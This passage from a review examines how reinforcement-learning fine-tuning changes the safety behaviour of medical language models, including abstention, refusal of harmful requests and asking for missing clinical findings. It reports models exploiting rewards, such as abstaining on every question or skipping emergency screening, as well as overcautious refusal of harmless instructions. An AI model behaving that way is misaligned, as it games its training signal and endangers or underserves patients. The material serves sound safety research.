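on average, and abstaining is better whenever $p<(1+r)/2$. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this scheme on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added the option "I don't know". They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with GRPO. Before training, each model chose the new option for about 7% of questions.

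| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected reward than a blind guess, and both models stopped abstaining. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It had answered 47% of questions correctly before training, so answering every question would have given it an average reward of about −0.06, compared with 0.3 for abstaining.

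Qwen became selective about which questions it answered. Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% of questions to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%, so it would have answered about half of the extra questions it declined correctly had it attempted them. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to 10 points. The questions also contained all the necessary facts, so the test measured how the models handled uncertainty about their own knowledge, which is a different skill from noticing that a case is incomplete.

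### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied missing facts directly, though in mathematics. They had a language model rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. They then trained four Qwen and Llama models on ordinary problems using PPO, an older RL method that GRPO simplifies. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

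Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell in all four models after RL, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unsolvable word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. The starting rates were modest, so a large relative fall could amount to only a few percentage points. All the training problems had solutions, so "I don't know" never earned a reward.

In a second run, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the models after ordinary RL and after this mixed training.

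| Model | Refuses unsolvable word problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on solvable problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The mixed training preserved refusal in the three larger models and made it far more frequent than it had been before any RL. The smallest model needed 30% unsolvable problems to learn to refuse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on a harder set of 40 competition problems, and a mix with 50% unsolvable problems cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

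The rise in refusals of factual questions is encouraging for medicine, because the models' refusal training used only maths problems. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. About 13% of the rewritten problems that the researchers checked were faulty, and training may have rewarded models for refusing the ones that were still solvable. Shi and colleagues list clinical decisions among the areas that still need testing.

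### How far the effect extends to medicine

Later papers often cite the hallucination tax without measuring it again. *KARL* (2026) and *Abstain-R1* (2026) both assume that ordinary RL makes models less willing to abstain. *Abstain-R1* also trains a model to name the missing information after it abstains. This would suit clinical use, because a doctor can act on "I need the potassium level" but not on "I don't know".

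*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models, s1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without reasoning training. They often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning contained expressions of doubt. However, both models learned to reason by imitating written examples, so the drop isn't direct evidence about RL.

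The closest medical experiment is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, which trained MedGemma-4B on simulated patients. At each step, the model either asks for a finding, for a small reward penalty, or commits to an action. When GRPO training rewarded only the outcome, average reward often rose while the model asked for fewer findings, sometimes only one. In an example with high-risk abdominal pain, the best possible strategy collects four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the trained model committed to an action after one.

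Skipping a question that screens for emergencies can earn a model a higher average reward because serious cases are rare. If asking the question lowers the reward by 0.05 and the answer changes the right action for one patient in 50, asking raises the average reward only if the penalty for the wrong action is more than 2.5. With a smaller penalty, training teaches the model to skip the question.

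The paper also describes a model that had learned from SFT to gather information carefully. RL raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but worsened its performance on high-risk cases. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results on the diagnostic task across three training runs. But the diagnostic test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to measure how often the model would fail on such patients.

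RL also did not reliably repair gaps in the supervised examples. When those examples lacked a rare high-risk situation, the model often failed to learn the right action during RL, even though it could still sample that action.

### Refusals of harmful requests

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found much better results for refusals. They tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or programming. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

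The average for RL combines opposite changes. The table gives the share of harmful responses on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
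| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The improvements came from a mathematics model that already complied with most harmful prompts before RL. The 32B model, which started with much more safety behaviour, gave about 58 more harmful responses per 1,000 prompts after RL, an increase too large to attribute to chance. RL still did far less damage than SFT.

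Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when safety survives. They treat each way of responding, $r$, as having a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the change in the average chance of a safe response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

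If safety and success are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But abstention is related to success, because a request for a missing test never matches the answer key. At the optimum with $\beta=0.1$, such requests almost disappear, as in the earlier example of reverse KL.

The theory therefore explains why refusals survive and why abstention collapses. However, it describes only the best policy for each prompt, not how training affects responses to prompts outside the training data. Training on mathematics can still change responses to harmful requests through shared weights, which may be what happened to the 32B model.

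None of these runs used medical training. *Retaining by Doing* included two sets of safety prompts, but reported the results only as part of an average. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, and standard LoRA training substantially weakened its refusals on three general safety tests. The paper's method, which preserves the geometry of the model's internal representations, protected refusals better but slightly reduced performance on the new task. This was supervised training, so medical RL could weaken refusals less.

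Tests with medical requests go back to *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which contains 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as a request for ways to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. Medical models complied more readily than general models with safety training. Neither the medical models nor the general models they were built on had received safety training, so the difference wasn't due to forgetting. After medical models were fine-tuned on 900 harmful requests paired with safe responses, they complied less and their medical exam scores stayed about the same.

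*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Larger and more recent models tended to be safer.

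Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models in the same test. Medical training lowered the violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs. The medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. A developer can't infer from these results whether medical training has protected or damaged refusals in a given model. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of other kinds of medical training.

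### Rewarding safety directly

The best evidence that RL can improve safety behaviour comes from *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on more than 57,000 simulated cases. In each case, the model interviewed a patient played by another language model, then submitted a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan. About 2% of the training mix was adversarial cases, in which patients might play down symptoms or resist going to hospital.

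The reward is a quality score between 0 and 3 minus a penalty between 0 and 3. The quality score covers diagnosis, management, history-taking, communication, documentation and style. A grader model checks for specific safety failures, each with its own penalty. The table gives the failure rates on 200 new adversarial cases.

| Safety failure | Penalty | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 2 | 65.5% | 43.5% |
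| Missed a red flag | 3 | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Contraindicated action | 3 | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Urgency set too low | 3 | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms. Diagnostic accuracy on the same cases rose from 81% to 88%, so safety improved without a loss of accuracy. The fall in contraindicated actions, from 43 cases to 33, could be due to chance. Urgency failures rose from 8 cases to 9 despite the maximum penalty, possibly because they were too rare in training to produce much of a signal.

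The same automated grading system supplied the reward and scored this test, and the researchers acknowledge that it favours the trained model. Doctors who didn't know which model was which gave more independent support. They reviewed 97 other cases and rated the trained model's management plan safer in 42.3%, equally safe in 54.6% and less safe in 3.1%.

The study includes no run without the penalties, so it can't isolate their effect. The trained model also held longer interviews, with the median rising from about 18 turns to 23, and the reward for thorough history-taking could have reduced missed red flags by itself. MedAgent-R1 provides a cleaner comparison on a different measure, since its HealthBench safety score rose clearly only when the reward required evidence as well as a correct answer.

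The *ResidencyRL* reward caps the total penalty at 3 points. A missed red flag already incurs the full 3 points, so a contraindicated action in the same consultation adds no further penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't train the model to avoid a second serious error after it has made one.

### Constraints with a Lagrange multiplier

With any fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour, training can make a model less safe if the gain in accuracy reward exceeds the added penalty. For example, one policy might earn 0.70 for accuracy and miss 8% of necessary referrals, while a more careful one earns 0.62 and misses 1%. With a penalty weight of 1, their total rewards are 0.62 and 0.61, so training favours the first policy even though it misses eight times as many referrals.

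A constraint instead sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the average safety cost $J_C$ and lets the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, adjust during training:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\epsilon$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward, and the policy maximises $J_R-\lambda(J_C-\epsilon)$. With a limit $\epsilon$ of 2%, the less careful policy exceeds the limit by 6 percentage points, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.08/0.07 (about 1.14), the careful policy scores higher.

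*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to simulated primary care, using 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners. A model can question or examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer the patient to a specialist. Among existing models, diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee safety. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated.

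GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier did better than ordinary GRPO, but the trained model still failed to refer 165 of the 201 test patients who needed a referral (82.1%). Chen and colleagues describe the result as far from clinically acceptable. The multiplier can make safe behaviour more frequent only if that behaviour appears among the sampled answers, so a model that hardly ever refers patients may need examples of referral first.

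Even when training satisfies a constraint, the constraint limits only the average failure rate across the training cases, so a model could meet a 2% limit by handling common emergencies well and missing every case of a rare one. Separate limits for each kind of emergency would prevent this, but each kind would need enough training cases to estimate its failure rate.

### Comparing the protections

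The protections differ in where researchers have tested them.

| Protection | Tests of medical behaviour | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety terms in the reward | Liévin and colleagues, simulated consultations; Jha and colleagues, exam questions | General safety prompts |
| Constraint with a multiplier | Chen and colleagues, simulated primary care | – |
| Safety examples in training | Han and colleagues, with SFT only | Shi and colleagues, with RL on mathematics |
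| Closeness to the starting model | No direct test of medical refusals or abstention | Cho and colleagues, general harmful prompts |

Safety terms in the reward have the strongest medical evidence. They work only for failures a developer thinks to list and a grader can detect, and they can make a model overcautious. To counter this, *InvThink* (2025), a method for general safety training, can optionally deduct 0.3 when the model refuses a request that a safety judge considers harmless. A clinical reward could likewise deduct points for needless referrals.

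Adding cases with missing facts to the RL training set takes little extra work and gave large gains in mathematics. It is a promising way to teach clinical models to abstain, but it has not yet been tested in medical RL. A developer would need to include complete cases too, or the model could learn to abstain on anything unfamiliar.

Keeping the model close to its starting point is best used as a supplement to reward terms for safe behaviour. It can't add a safe behaviour that the starting model lacked, and in MedAgent-R1 a small KL penalty didn't stop unsupported claims from nearly doubling. It may still help preserve refusals and other behaviours that the reward doesn't cover, since developers can't write a reward term for everything a model already does well.

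### Testing before and after

Because none of these methods guarantees safety, developers need to test the model before and after RL on the same cases, with the same instructions and sampling settings. If SFT came before RL, they should also test the model from before SFT. Otherwise they could blame RL for the loss of a safety behaviour that SFT had already removed, or conclude that a behaviour survived training when SFT had already made it much weaker.

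Testing a safety behaviour requires cases that call for it and similar cases that don't. For abstention, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) provides the first kind by removing key details from medical exam questions. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) includes the second kind, where some information is missing but a model can still reach a judgement. It uses clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke adds 2 points, so if treatment starts at 2 points, a doctor can decide without knowing whether the patient also has diabetes.

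Nakao and Takemoto did the same for refusals by rewriting each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one. When they added a safety reminder to the prompt, the 4-billion-weight version of MedGemma refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, compared with 7.0% without it. A test with only harmful instructions would have missed this problem and made the model look safer.

The final test should use a different grader from the one that supplied the reward, because RL may have taught the model to exploit the reward grader's weaknesses. Doctors should check a sample of the new grader's judgements, including cases it marked as safe. Developers should also repeat the training with different random seeds if they can. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, some but not all outcome-only runs collapsed on high-risk cases.

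### How many cases a test needs

A perfect result on a small test says little about rare failures. If a model fails in a fraction $f$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 4.9%, so a clean result on 300 cases only just rules out a true rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.9%. The usual 95% upper limit after $n$ cases without a failure is

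$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The diagnostic test described above had only two high-risk cases, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

Detecting a change takes more cases than most safety tests include. To have an 80% chance of telling failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

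$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. For rates of 2% and 4%, this gives about 1,140 per model. The 200 cases in the *ResidencyRL* test were far too few to detect such a doubling. Its result for urgency is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 4.5.

The formula assumes that each model gets different cases. Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because the tester can count how many failures are new and how many have disappeared. If the trained model still fails every case that the starting model failed, about 390 cases are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 1,140.

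To show that safety behaviour survived training, a developer has to decide in advance how large an increase in the failure rate would be acceptable, then show that the true increase is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove this. If the true failure rate is 2% both before and after training, ruling out an increase of 1 percentage point takes about 2,420 cases per model, with an 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% error rate.

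These numbers apply to each behaviour separately, and only cases that test that behaviour count. If one patient in 100 has an emergency, 30,000 ordinary cases contain about 300 emergencies, so testers have to collect or write more emergency cases. Ten slightly reworded versions of one case provide much less information than cases from ten different patients.

### Planned changes to regulated devices

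In the United States, a medical device developer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes how a developer can instead submit a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time. These plans are optional, and the guidance's recommendations are not binding.

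The FDA asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the developer intends to make, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The modification protocol explains how the developer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria fixed in advance, and release updates to users. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

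If a model undergoes further RL, the plan's acceptance criteria would be a natural place to include before-and-after tests of safety behaviour. The guidance doesn't prescribe which tests to use or how many cases to include. A plan with criteria only for diagnostic accuracy could allow an update that made the model more accurate but less likely to ask for a missing clinical test. If an update fails the plan's criteria, the developer can't release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.
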